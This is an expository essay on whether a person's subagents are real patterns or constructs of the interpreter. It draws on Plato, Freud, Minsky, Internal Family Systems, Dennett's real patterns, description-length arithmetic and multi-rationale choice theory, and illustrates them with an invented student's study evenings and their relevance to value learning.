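# Whether a person's subagents are real patterns or constructs of the observer

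## What are a person's subagents, and what is in dispute about them?

A subagent, or part, is a component of one person to which people ascribe goals, and perhaps beliefs, of its own. People use the idea in everyday speech, as when someone says that part of her wants to take a new job and part of her wants to stay where she is. Philosophers, psychotherapists and computer scientists have turned this figure of speech into theories, which disagree about how many parts a person has and what the parts are like. A more basic disagreement is about whether the parts exist before anyone describes them or are created by the description.

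A split is a way of dividing one person into subagents. It specifies how many there are, what each one wants, and how they jointly produce action. An interpreter is whoever or whatever assigns a split to a person, and can be a therapist, a scientist, the person herself or a computer program. A person's policy is the complete rule for what she does in every situation, including situations that never arise. An interpreter sees only some of the behaviour the policy produces, perhaps hears the person's own account, and has to guess the rest. Value learning means having an AI make such guesses, by inferring what a person wants or values from evidence about her. An AI that represents someone as having several sets of goals has adopted a split, whether or not its designers thought of it that way.

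### Where the idea comes from

The most famous argument for the idea is in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates claims that every human soul has three parts: reason, spirit (the part that loves honour and flares up in anger) and appetite. He starts from a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* likens to the principle of non-contradiction. A single thing cannot act in two opposite ways towards one object at the same time, or undergo two opposite effects from it, unless different aspects of the thing are involved. But a man can want to drink and at the same time hold back because he reckons that drinking would be bad for him. A single undivided thing could not do both, so Socrates assigns the desire to appetite and the restraint to reason. The story of Leontius is meant to separate spirit from appetite. Leontius longs to look at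 some corpses and is disgusted at the same time. He covers his face and struggles, but at last runs up to them and, in the translation that *Agency in Plato's Republic* uses, tells his own eyes to "take your fill of the fine sight". Socrates credits each part with beliefs, emotions and desires, so his division is not simply between thinking and feeling.

Sigmund Freud, in *The Ego and the Id* (1923), also divided the mind into three parts, though different ones. The id contains the passions. The ego stands for reason and common sense and controls movement. The super-ego, which forms out of a child's relation to its parents, issues commands and prohibitions to the ego. Freud compared the ego to a rider on a stronger horse, who often has to guide the horse where it already wants to go. He warned against separating the ego from the id too sharply, since he took the ego to be a specially differentiated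 part of the id.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed a much finer division of the mind, into many small processes that he called agents. In the book's *Prologue* he described each agent as mindless by itself. In his account, intelligence comes from the way they connect. One of his examples, in the section *Emotional Exploitation*, is a person trying to stay awake and work, whose agents for Work use Anger to turn off Sleep, much as one might use a stick to extend one's reach. *Examining the Society of Mind*, a commentary on the theory, points out that Minsky's agents are quite specialised while human beings are general-purpose, so the word "society" can mislead if it suggests a crowd of little people.

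In psychotherapy, the idea is most prominent in Internal Family Systems (IFS), founded by the family therapist Richard Schwartz. According to *Development of the internal family systems model* (2023), he began developing it about four decades earlier, while struggling to help clients at serious risk of harming themselves or others. He began to look for positive intentions behind their most harmful thoughts, and he applied ideas from family therapy to the inner life of a single person. An outline of the method, *Basic Assumptions of the IFS Model*, sorts parts into groups. Managers run daily life and try to keep the person in control. Exiles are young parts that have been through trauma. Firefighters react when an exile's feelings break through, for instance by drinking or binge-eating. According to the outline, everyone also has a Self, which is on a different level from the parts and can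 and should lead them.

Kaj Sotala combined several of these ideas in a series of essays that he began in January 2019 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. People usually think of themselves and others as agents who act on their beliefs and goals. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, called this a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to affect the result. His main example was akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, which he explained as disagreement among subagents. One essay, *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, starts with a robot that must avoid catastrophes while learning by trial and error, and develops it into a design that closely resembles the IFS model. The essay shows that such a mind could arise from known kinds of mechanism, but leaves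 open whether human minds did. A reader who commented under the *Sequence introduction* had tried to check by looking inward, and reported that agents appeared and began to argue about whether they represented anything in the brain or were all invented by one fanciful part.

### Mara's evenings

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose Mara plans to study for an exam on 200 evenings. She studies on 140 of them and spends the other 60 on her phone. Three people who know her look at the record of those evenings.

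Mara's brother sees one agent, who wants to pass the exam but fails to act on that on 30 per cent of evenings. Her flatmate sees two subagents, a planner who cares about the exam and a thrill-seeker who cares about whatever is on the phone. In the flatmate's view, the planner prevailed on 140 evenings and the thrill-seeker on 60. Her doctor also sees two subagents, but they are a rested self who wants to study and a tired self who wants relief. On the doctor's reading, Mara was rested on 140 evenings and tired on 60.

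All three readings reproduce the totals exactly, so we can't use the totals to choose between them, but more detail might help. If the phone evenings mostly follow short nights, that seems to support the doctor's reading. But the flatmate can reply that lack of sleep weakens the planner, and the brother can reply that tired people slip more. Since each of them can explain the new fact by adding to their account, it is unclear whether they still disagree about Mara or only about how to describe her.

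The answer affects how an AI should help someone. Suppose Mara gives the record to an AI assistant and asks for help with her evenings. If the brother is right, the phone evenings are errors that carry no information about what she values, and the assistant might as well lock the phone at seven. If the flatmate is right, locking the phone would mean taking the planner's side against another part of Mara, and the assistant would need a reason to do that. If the doctor is right, locking the phone would leave an exhausted woman in front of a textbook, and it would be better to move the studying to the morning. The assistant can't stay neutral by taking the record at face value, because treating Mara as someone who simply likes seven parts study to three parts phone is also an interpretation, and it would lead the assistant to change nothing.

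### Whether, how many, and what each wants

People who argue about subagents often treat three separate questions as one: whether a person has parts at all, how many there are, and what each of them wants. As the theories above show, answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

IFS holds that parts exist, and the IFS Institute's *Healing Interventions for Protective Systems* describes the mind as "naturally multiple". The outline of the method specifies only an "indeterminate number" of parts. IFS also holds, in general terms, that every part wants something positive for the person, however badly it goes about getting it. So an IFS therapist can be a realist about the existence of parts and their good intentions without holding a view on how many there are. Freud, by contrast, fixed the number and had no doubt that there was an id, but he wrote that the id "has achieved no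 unified will", so there may be no single answer to what it wants.

Plato's argument from conflict shows why the questions are separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle about opposites can show where some division must lie, but it cannot by itself show what the parts on either side are like. To describe them, Socrates turns to broader patterns in how people live, such as the differences between lovers of wisdom, honour and money. The number of parts is also disputed. Some scholars doubt that the Leontius story warrants a third part, and others worry that appetite holds so many attitudes that the same argument would divide it further.

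Even the question of how many there are is ambiguous unless it specifies what to count. In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs distinguishes a persona, which emerges from mental processes, from the substrate that underlies those processes. A person can have many conflicting personas in a single substrate. If that is right, some people who answer "one" and some who answer "many" do not contradict each other.

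### Four positions

Strong realism is the view that one way of dividing a person into subagents is correct because it matches separate structures or processes inside the person. Its best argument is that it would explain why talk of parts works when it does. If Mara has one system that pursues the exam and another that pursues excitement, with real boundaries between them, then her flatmate has described real systems, and the description should also hold in situations that nobody has yet observed. It should also be possible, at least in principle, to change one system without changing the other. Taken at face value, Socrates' account treats reason, spirit and appetite in roughly this way, with each part resembling an independent agent, though some scholars take the three to be merely conceptual, like subsets of a set. The IFS outline is also realist about the existence of parts, which it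 describes as affected but not created by experience, and as always in existence "either as potential or actuality". But a part that exists only potentially, and has never shown itself, is hard to distinguish from one that does not exist.

On the pattern view, subagents are real if describing them predicts and compresses behaviour, even if several ways of dividing a person pass that test. The standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counted a pattern as real when it allows a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list. On this view, "the thrill-seeker" can refer to something real even if there is no little person in Mara's head. Two writers on therapeutic work with parts come close to this view. MacIver (2021), in *My conception of parts work*, starts from "stuck modes", coherent bundles of emotional reactions that are useful to think of as person-like because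 each feels like a discrete thing. Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, discusses an IFS case study of a client with a "confuser" part, which distracts her whenever she thinks about something unpleasant. He doubts that her brain contains a sentient agent trying to confuse her. He suggests it is more likely that she once happened to become confused while uncomfortable, the confusion pushed the discomfort out of awareness, and some learning process now repeats the response. When the therapist has her talk to the confuser, they are in effect accessing that learned rule and may be able to change it. Sotala offers this as his own interpretation, which is also partly strong realist because he thinks there are literal subroutines in the brain behind the pattern.

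Constructivists hold that a split exists only relative to an interpreter's concepts, interests or values. Their case starts from the observation that people get by with many models of the same person. In *The Self*, a draft chapter for a later book, Minsky (2005) imagines a man called Charles who finds his friend Joan helpful and inclined to undervalue herself at work, but selfish and inclined to overrate herself in company. Either model makes new mistakes when Charles stretches it to cover both settings. Minsky doubted that one unified model would do better, and he thought it usually more sensible to ask which of one's self-models would "best serve your present purposes" than to ask what one's identity is. He compared this to the way a mechanic may need to think about a car that will not start in terms of mechanical parts, electrical circuits or fuel. The comparison supports less than a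 thorough constructivist needs, because the car has its brakes and wiring whatever the mechanic is trying to do. The mechanic's purpose affects which true description is useful, but not which descriptions are true. Minsky himself was a constructivist only in part, since he regarded the mind as literally an assembly of parts with different jobs. A thorough constructivist would argue instead that describing 60 of Mara's evenings as slips already depends on somebody's view of what her evenings are for.

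The remaining position is that a person has several desires but no parts. *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*, by Barry and Nally, quotes Alasdair MacIntyre's 1966 objection to Plato, who assumes that nobody can want to do something and want not to do it at the same time. MacIntyre replied that one person can have both desires, which are incompatible only in that they cannot both be satisfied. Thomas Hobbes had avoided parts in another way, by explaining mental conflict as opposing attitudes that rapidly alternate.

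The denier can argue that Mara's record does not require parts. Wanting to study and wanting to look at a phone are desires for different things, like wanting champagne and wanting a martini, and Plato's principle allows an undivided soul to have both. It also allows her to study on some evenings and scroll on others. Plato's argument would divide her only if she were drawn to the phone and recoiled from it at the same moment, as Leontius did with the corpses, and a tally of evenings cannot show that. If she reported such moments, and the denier could not explain them as fast alternation, they would count in favour of parts. They would also be a problem for her doctor's account, in which a rested self and a tired self take turns and so cannot conflict at the same moment.

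## When is a pattern in behaviour real rather than read into it?

Mara's brother, flatmate and doctor all predict her in the same way. Each picks out something that acts (Mara herself, a planner, a tired self), assumes that it wants something, and works out what it will do to get it. They are taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked when such beliefs and desires are really there and when people only read them in. His answer includes the test of brief description that the pattern view applies to subagents.

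### The intentional stance

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) quotes Dennett's earlier work to explain his three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the object's make-up, which suits a rock sliding down a slope. An observer taking the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the object will work as designed, as most people do with their computers. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

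The observer starts by assuming that the agent believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. jbkjr gives the example of people discussing AI in a pub while a television shows a football match. They will probably leave with beliefs about whichever of the two they care about. The observer also starts by assuming that the agent wants what nearly everyone wants, such as food, comfort and entertainment, and that it is perfectly rational. The observer then relaxes the assumption of rationality where the agent falls short.

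Mara's flatmate applies this procedure to Mara twice, once for the planner and once for the thrill-seeker. The planner should want to pass the exam and should know how many chapters remain, while the thrill-seeker should want amusement and should know which friends post in the evening. Both parts have had all of Mara's experience, so the flatmate must give them different interests before giving them different beliefs.

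Dennett thought that belief is objective, but that an observer can discern it only from the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well that stance predicts behaviour. But in a comment on jbkjr's article, Charlie Steiner noted that the same person can be described from the intentional stance in several ways, depending on the environment and on what the observer hopes to gain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also commented on the article, pointing out that predicting well in observed circumstances doesn't guarantee predicting well in new ones.

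### Dots, bits and noise

Many philosophers thought that beliefs must either exist, like viruses, or not exist, like banshees. Dennett wanted a position in between, and he compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists have good reason to use it. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost, is just as well defined but useless. A subagent, such as a person's inner thrill-seeker, could be a useful abstraction like the centre of gravity or a useless one like the lost sock center.

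To explain what makes the difference, he printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which makes a pattern of five black bars that he called bar code. He varied the amount of random noise in the printing. In frame D the bars are almost perfect, and in frames A and C, with 25 per cent noise, they are still visible. In frame F the noise is so heavy that nobody could distinguish it from random dots.

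Suppose someone has to send a frame to a person who cannot see it. The sender can always list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits, one for each black or white dot. Dennett called this list the bit map. For frame D, a much shorter message can describe the bars and then list the few dots that break the pattern. Frame F has so many exceptions that this method saves nothing. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett inverted this definition to say that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

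A sender can't cheat by giving each frame a name and sending only the letter F, because the naming system would have to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and the names would then need to be up to 900 bits long. Likewise, an interpreter who invents a new subagent for each thing a person does has only renamed her actions.

On this account a pattern can be real even if a particular observer can't see it. If someone replaces each group of four dots in frame B with a single symbol, a human reader will no longer notice any bars. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. So observers differ in which patterns they can pick up, and also in what they want from them. One person may need an exact copy of frame A, another may need to know only that it is bar code with 25 per cent noise, and a third may not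 care about the noise.

### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. With any other number, it is off. Nothing about the grid is hidden, so anyone who applies this rule can predict its whole future without error.

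In Conway's Game of Life, some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape after four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. Another arrangement, called an eater, can destroy a glider that runs into it. No cell moves, but an observer who talks about gliders and eaters can predict a good deal without calculating every cell, though stray debris will occasionally make a prediction wrong. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If someone pauses the game and exchanges two cells between two gliders, the game continues exactly as before, and nothing on the grid determines which glider is now which. If subagents are patterns too, there may be no fact about whether a thrill-seeking subagent that appears in June is the same one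 that appeared in March.

In principle, one could build a computer out of gliders and eaters and have it play chess against itself. It would need about ten trillion cells, and predicting its next move from the rule would mean following all of them through a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could look for the best move instead. That prediction might fail, because the program might play badly or debris might break the machine, but it would take vastly less work. Dennett thought that people save work on the same scale when they predict that someone will duck if a brick flies at her head.

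The example shows that wants and plans can usefully describe something made entirely of parts that want nothing. It is less helpful on whether such descriptions need matching structures inside the system, because the chess player does have particular groups of cells that stand for particular pieces and moves. A strong realist can therefore accept the example and still look for similar groupings in Mara's brain.

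### What the pattern is a pattern of

Jerry Fodor, a strong realist about beliefs, held that they are real only if the pattern people dimly see in behaviour also appears, with less noise, as structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. In his view, a hidden process follows the pattern exactly, and errors then obscure it, much as noise obscured the bars in the frames. By this standard, Mara's thrill-seeker would have to be a mechanism in her brain that follows the pattern exactly, even though her evenings follow it only roughly.

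Dennett replied with a second set of frames, made in almost the reverse way. He scattered black dots around five centres, so that the bars faded gradually at the sides. Then he repeatedly picked out three dots in a column and gave them all the colour of the majority. This gave the bars fairly sharp edges, although he had put none in. A careful observer can tell these frames from the originals, but may still do best to describe both as bar code. Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland suspected that language has a similar effect on minds. The dispositions behind a person's words may be complicated, but look definite because words are separate and definite. Mara's division into a planner and a thrill-seeker might likewise look cleaner once she has the two words for it.

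Churchland drew a more radical conclusion, and expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether. Dennett called this a hunch, and argued that a description of every neuron would predict more but might be too cumbersome for most people to want to use. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this misses Churchland's point, because Churchland wanted a complete explanation without exceptions, however hard it was to use. Champagne objects instead that no science meets that standard. Astronomers, for example, use Newton's laws, which compress the positions of the planets and leave out many details, rather than treating a list of every position as knowledge.

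Richard Rorty, by contrast, held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett answered that Rorty could not then explain why talk of beliefs is a better guide to people than astrology. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but people have become rich only by selling them to others, not by betting on them. Dennett called his own view mild realism, and it was close to Donald Davidson's. Both thought that statements about beliefs measure something spread through a person's dispositions, and that beliefs are real enough if the measurements predict well. Dennett claimed that Fodor and Churchland had both gone far beyond the evidence, but not that he had refuted them.

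### Jones and Brown

If a pattern is anything that shortens the description of some data, the same data can contain several patterns. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as a bar code, and sets his odds expecting it to fail often. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His description is longer and harder to use, but it fails only about 5 per cent of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, yet he gets just as rich as Brown, because Brown has to work hard for each prediction while he can place more bets.

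Jones and Brown have little to disagree about so far, because Brown has kept Jones's pattern and added another. They differ over whether to accept a longer description in return for fewer exceptions. Dennett thought the choice depends on how quickly one can use each description, how dangerous mistakes are, and how much effort one can spare. He added that evolution and culture have already made most such choices, and that scientists make one whenever they use Newton's physics instead of Einstein's because it is good enough.

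In Dennett's second and more serious case, Jones and Brown both interpret a woman called Ella by assigning her beliefs, desires and intentions. They agree in outline but differ in detail, because each has simplified her differently and so treats different things she does as noise. They often make the same prediction, but sometimes they disagree and one of them is right. Each of these successes looks like evidence for that person's interpretation. But both may have them, and the successes may not help either person improve his interpretation. In that case, Dennett argued, they do not show that one interpretation is closer to the truth.

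Dennett chose a disturbing example to show that such differences need not be trivial. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett denied that her suicide would prove that Brown understood her better. Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett accepted that a close look at the last seconds before she acted would have favoured Brown, but thought that anyone who looks so closely has left the intentional stance. Brown and Jones had both chosen to ignore such details in order to have a description they could use.

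Dennett did not think that every interpretation can survive in this way. If Jones had to claim that Ella fired the gun because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and had to invent a fantasy to explain why she thought so, his interpretation would be wrong. But Dennett claimed that two interpretations could both be compact and reliable over the long run yet disagree about crucial cases. No deeper fact would then make one of them the description of Ella's real beliefs. The two patterns would be equally real, and the choice between them would be "up to the observer".

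This is a form of indeterminacy, in which two interpretations both work and no further fact decides between them. The idea comes from W. V. Quine, who argued that two manuals for translating a language could differ in this way. Davidson thought this was almost trivial, and compared the two manuals to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejected the comparison. Someone who reads 32 degrees Fahrenheit expects the same weather as someone who reads 0 degrees Celsius, but Jones and Brown can expect different things of Ella.

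Indeterminacy can also arise when interpreters agree about everything that will happen. Dennett described two people who predict the same behaviour from a device but think it is running different programs. Both think the device occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which events are errors. He thought the question of which program it was really running had no answer. Similarly, two people could agree on how often Mara will use her phone and still disagree about whether she is making a mistake when she does.

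Dennett argued that a pair of interpretations like those of Ella is possible, but he gave no real example, and he conceded that in many cases one interpretation may eventually do better. Whether one must do better depends largely on the dispute with Fodor. If a clean process inside Ella generates her behaviour, enough evidence should favour the interpretation that matches it. If her behaviour only approximates an ideal order, as the second set of frames approximated bar code, two good approximations need not converge. The purpose of the choice also matters. A hospital might reasonably prefer Brown's interpretation even if it produced more false alarms, because missing a suicide is so much worse. That would be a reason to act on the interpretation, but it would not make it truer.

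### Mara's evenings in bits

The readings of Mara's evenings need more detail before anyone can apply this test to them. Saying that the planner prevailed on whichever evenings she studied predicts nothing. Suppose the flatmate now says that the thrill-seeker acts when the phone is in sight and the planner acts when it is not, while the doctor says that the tired self acts after less than six hours' sleep. They check the 200 evenings and find that the phone was in sight on 60 and that 60 followed a short night, though the two sets only partly overlap. All the figures in this example are invented.

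The description length of a reading is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state its exceptions. Gładziejewski illustrates this with a string of 16 binary digits, using a simplified count of one bit per exception. A model that repeats "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state but gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. A model that repeats a block of eight digits twice takes 8 bits to state but gets only two digits wrong, for a total of 10. The second model therefore gives the shorter description, and both are shorter than copying out all 16 digits.

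In a longer record, the number of bits needed to identify the exceptions depends on how common they are. An efficient code uses about −log₂ *P* bits for an event of probability *P*. If a share *e* of *n* evenings are exceptions, identifying them takes about *n* × [−*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)] bits. Exceptions make up 30 per cent of the evenings for Mara's brother, so identifying them takes 0.88 bits an evening, or 176 bits in all.

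| Description | Exceptions | Bits for exceptions | Bits for model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of all evenings | none | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One agent who studies | 60 (30%) | 176 | 10 | 186 |
| Two parts, split by whether the phone is in sight | 20 (10%) | 94 | 30 | 124 |
| Two parts, split by tiredness | 24 (12%) | 106 | 18 | 124 |

All three readings pass Dennett's test, though the brother's only just does. The flatmate's and the doctor's tie at 124 bits, because the flatmate's has fewer exceptions but a longer model. They still disagree about particular evenings. When Mara has slept badly and the phone is in a drawer, the flatmate expects her to study and the doctor expects her to fetch the phone. Suppose their predictions differed on 24 evenings, and the flatmate was right on 14 and the doctor on 10. On another 10 evenings, both were wrong.

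Combining the two models gives a slightly longer description than using either alone. Someone who used both could be fairly confident whenever they agreed, and would need only 79 bits for the exceptions, but stating both models takes another 48, for a total of 127. Over 2,000 evenings with the same proportions, however, the combination would be the shortest, at 837 bits compared with 968 for the flatmate's description and 1,077 for the doctor's. That longer record would show that both sleep and the sight of the phone matter, but not whether they shift the balance between two parts, bring out different selves, or act on a single person who is easily distracted and often tired.

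These totals also assume that the receiver already knows where the phone was and how long Mara slept. Suñé and Martínez's *Real patterns and indispensability* uses a measure of this kind, conditional complexity, in its account of patterns. Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data from another. Also reporting where the phone was each evening would take another 176 bits, and the total of 300 would be longer than the plain list. So the splits compress what Mara does given her circumstances, which is also what a person needs to know to predict her.

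A more serious difficulty is that a rule without goals does at least as well as the flatmate's model. The rule is that Mara uses her phone if it is in sight and studies if it is not. It is wrong on the same 20 evenings, so its exceptions also take 94 bits, and stating it should take no more than the 30 bits of the flatmate's model. Compression shows that the position of the phone makes a difference, but not that any part of Mara wants excitement. The goal of checkmate saves bits in the Game of Life because it predicts moves in a vast number of positions that nobody has listed. A thrill-seeker might also save bits in this way if the flatmate could use it to predict what Mara does when her phone is broken or a friend offers her a concert ticket. Whether that would make it an agent and not just a habit is a further question.

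### Can the test be stricter?

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse argued in 2021 that compression is not enough to show that a pattern is real, because people often have to interpret data before there is anything to compress. An article from the Santa Fe Institute describes his example, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner to warn colleagues against overinterpreting scans. They obtained a signal that appeared to track thoughts about other people's points of view. Millhouse's criterion applies to the interpretation itself. A system really has the pattern if a short program can translate the system's physical states into the terms of the model. The longer the program must be, the more the interpreter is reading into the system.

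This helps against interpreters who defend a split by making special excuses. If the flatmate says that the thrill-seeker was in charge on some evenings when Mara studied, but that it enjoyed the textbook, a program that assigned evenings to parts would need an extra instruction for each of those evenings. But it does not distinguish the flatmate's original model from the doctor's, since one program would only have to check where the phone was and the other how long Mara slept. It might distinguish them if researchers could apply it to her brain, where one split might be much easier to translate than the other.

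In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross tried another way to remove the observer's choice. They objected that Dennett's account allows too many real patterns and makes a pattern's reality depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. Under their definition, which McAllister (2026) quotes in full in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, a real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which someone found it and have a more economical encoding than the bit map. It must also be indispensable, so it does not count if a physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern of lower logical depth (roughly, one that takes less computation to unpack).

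McAllister objects that this would leave at most one real pattern in any dataset, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to think the world is like that. Measurements of sea level, for example, contain several patterns at once. The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge at the equator, variations in gravity create broad hills and valleys, and tides, currents and wind cause smaller local variations. Suñé and Martínez accept the demand for indispensability but argue that Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to enforce it, and they propose a replacement that uses conditional complexity.

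Under a rough version of their demand, the flatmate's and doctor's models of Mara each make the other unnecessary. Once someone has the flatmate's model, the doctor's takes 18 bits to state and saves only 15 on exceptions. Once someone has the doctor's model, the flatmate's takes 30 bits to state and saves only 27. Under a rule against redundancy, the interpreter would keep only one model, but the rule would not determine which one on this record.

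McAllister concludes that no test can separate real patterns from unreal ones. How well a pattern compresses a dataset depends on everything else that affected the data. Suppose the phone really does distract Mara, but she then takes a job with irregular night shifts. The phone might affect her as much as before, but the shifts could disrupt her behaviour so much that mentioning the phone no longer shortens a description of it. He infers that every pattern one can find in data, however noisy, has an equal claim to reflect some structure in the world. A defender of Dennett can accept that a real cause may fail to compress a particular record. But if every pattern is real, so is a self that takes over on dates divisible by seven, and Mara's flatmate would still need to know which patterns to rely on for predictions. McAllister would have the flatmate choose according to her own interests, since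 he thinks scientists choose the patterns they study that way.

### Is this instrumentalism under another name?

Instrumentalists hold that beliefs and desires are only tools for prediction. Many philosophers have suspected Dennett of being one, and have suspected that calling a useful tool a real pattern changes nothing. Champagne quotes Fodor's complaint that with instrumentalism "you get all the goodness and suffer none of the pain". If the complaint is fair, Mara's thrill-seeker is a convenient fiction.

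Against this, Gładziejewski argues that an observer chooses how much detail to give up and how much effort to spend on accuracy, but not whether a given description compresses the data. Dennett also thought that such patterns have causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. In an interview about the University of Arizona's essay collection *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse makes a similar claim for science in general. He rejects the view that idealised models are merely useful fictions, and thinks information theory can help explain how we learn about reality from them.

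According to Suñé and Martínez, Ladyman and Ross accept that they are instrumentalists about individual objects of every kind, including chairs and electrons, but are realists about what science describes. If that is instrumentalism, it gives no more reason to doubt subagents than to doubt chairs or electrons. Dennett declined to call his view either realist or instrumentalist because he thought it was clearer than either label.

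These replies are convincing against someone who says the flatmate has made everything up, since she could win money by betting on where the phone is. They are weaker when she and the doctor both win their bets, because each can then point to a real pattern. Someone deciding whether to move Mara's phone or change her bedtime must then look for other evidence or rely on their own preferences.

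## Do a person's choices show how many selves there are and what each wants?

Mara's record lists what she did on 200 evenings, but not her other options each evening. An interpreter would learn more by watching her choose from different sets of options. Economists call a set of options a menu, and a record of what someone picks from every possible menu a choice function. Nobody could collect a choice function for more than a handful of options, since even ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more. But if an interpreter couldn't tell from a complete record how many selves Mara has, they couldn't tell from a partial one either.

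### What a single ordering rules out

The simplest explanation of a choice function is that the person ranks all the options and always picks the highest-ranked one available. Anyone who does this obeys what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whatever she picks from a menu, she also picks from any smaller menu that contains it. If she picks steak from ten dishes, she still picks it after the kitchen runs out of seven of the others.

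Conversely, if a choice function obeys the rule, exactly one ordering explains it. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) describes a quick way to find that ordering. Whatever she picks from the full menu goes first, whatever she picks once that is gone goes second, and so on. This ordering shows what she wants only if she picks what she likes best. Someone who always took the dish she liked least would also obey the rule, and an interpreter who did not know how rational she was could infer the reverse of her true ordering. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) acknowledges that knowing more about the options could make an interpreter doubt an ordering, for instance if following it seemed to leave the person as badly off as possible.

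### The diner and the frog's legs

In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who breaks the rule. He orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Suppose also that he orders steak when the menu has only steak and frog's legs, and chicken when it has only chicken and frog's legs.

Kalai and colleagues proposed to explain such behaviour with more than one ordering. A set of orderings explains a choice function if, for every menu, the person picks the best available option according to at least one of them. Each ordering can stand for a self that decides for some menus and gets exactly what it wants from them, but it need not. The diner may simply have inferred from the frog's legs on the menu that the restaurant is likely to cook a good steak.

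A single ordering cannot explain the diner's choices, because he picks steak from the full menu but chicken when the only options are steak and chicken. Two orderings, one for each self, can explain them. The self that picks steak from the full menu must rank steak first, with either chicken or frog's legs second. That self would never take chicken over steak, so the other self must rank chicken above steak. Three orderings do that, with frog's legs first, second or last. Six pairs of orderings therefore fit his choices.

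His choice of steak over frog's legs excludes none of the six pairs, because the self that ranks steak first would make it. His choice of chicken over frog's legs requires at least one self to rank chicken above frog's legs. This leaves five pairs, excluding only the one in which one self ranks the dishes steak, frog's legs, chicken and the other ranks them frog's legs, chicken, steak.

| Self that picks steak from the full menu | Self that picks chicken over steak | Menus on which either self could have decided |
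|---|---|---|
| steak, chicken, frog's legs | chicken, steak, frog's legs | steak or frog's legs; chicken or frog's legs |
| steak, chicken, frog's legs | chicken, frog's legs, steak | chicken or frog's legs |
| steak, chicken, frog's legs | frog's legs, chicken, steak | none |
| steak, frog's legs, chicken | chicken, steak, frog's legs | steak or frog's legs |
| steak, frog's legs, chicken | chicken, frog's legs, steak | none |

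In one of these pairs, one self likes frog's legs best, although the diner never eats them. His choices cannot rule this self out, because it is in charge only when the menu has no frog's legs. For some menus, either self could have made the choice. If each way of assigning menus to selves is counted separately, the five pairs give ten accounts of the same four dinners.

An interpreter can narrow the list with a theory of which self makes which choices. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, call such a theory an ownership rule and argue that earlier work often neglected how selves resolve their conflicts. If one self chooses whenever frog's legs are on the menu, it must rank steak first, chicken second and frog's legs last. The other self only ever chooses between steak and chicken, so it could rank frog's legs anywhere, and three of the five pairs remain. In one of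 Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's examples, a rapid self chooses from menus of two and a contemplative self chooses from larger ones. Under that rule, the rapid self must rank chicken first, then steak, then frog's legs. The contemplative self must rank steak first, but its only choice doesn't show what it ranks second, so two pairs remain.

More choices could help decide between these theories. Suppose the diner can order steak, chicken or salmon. If frog's legs make the difference, the self that prefers chicken to steak is in charge, and he won't order steak. If the length of the menu makes the difference, the self that prefers steak is in charge, and he won't order chicken. But if he orders salmon, the choice favours neither theory.

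### Enough selves can explain anything

An interpreter can explain any choice function with enough preference orderings. If there are *N* options, *N* selves are enough, each with a different favourite, because the interpreter can always say that the self who likes the chosen option best was in charge.

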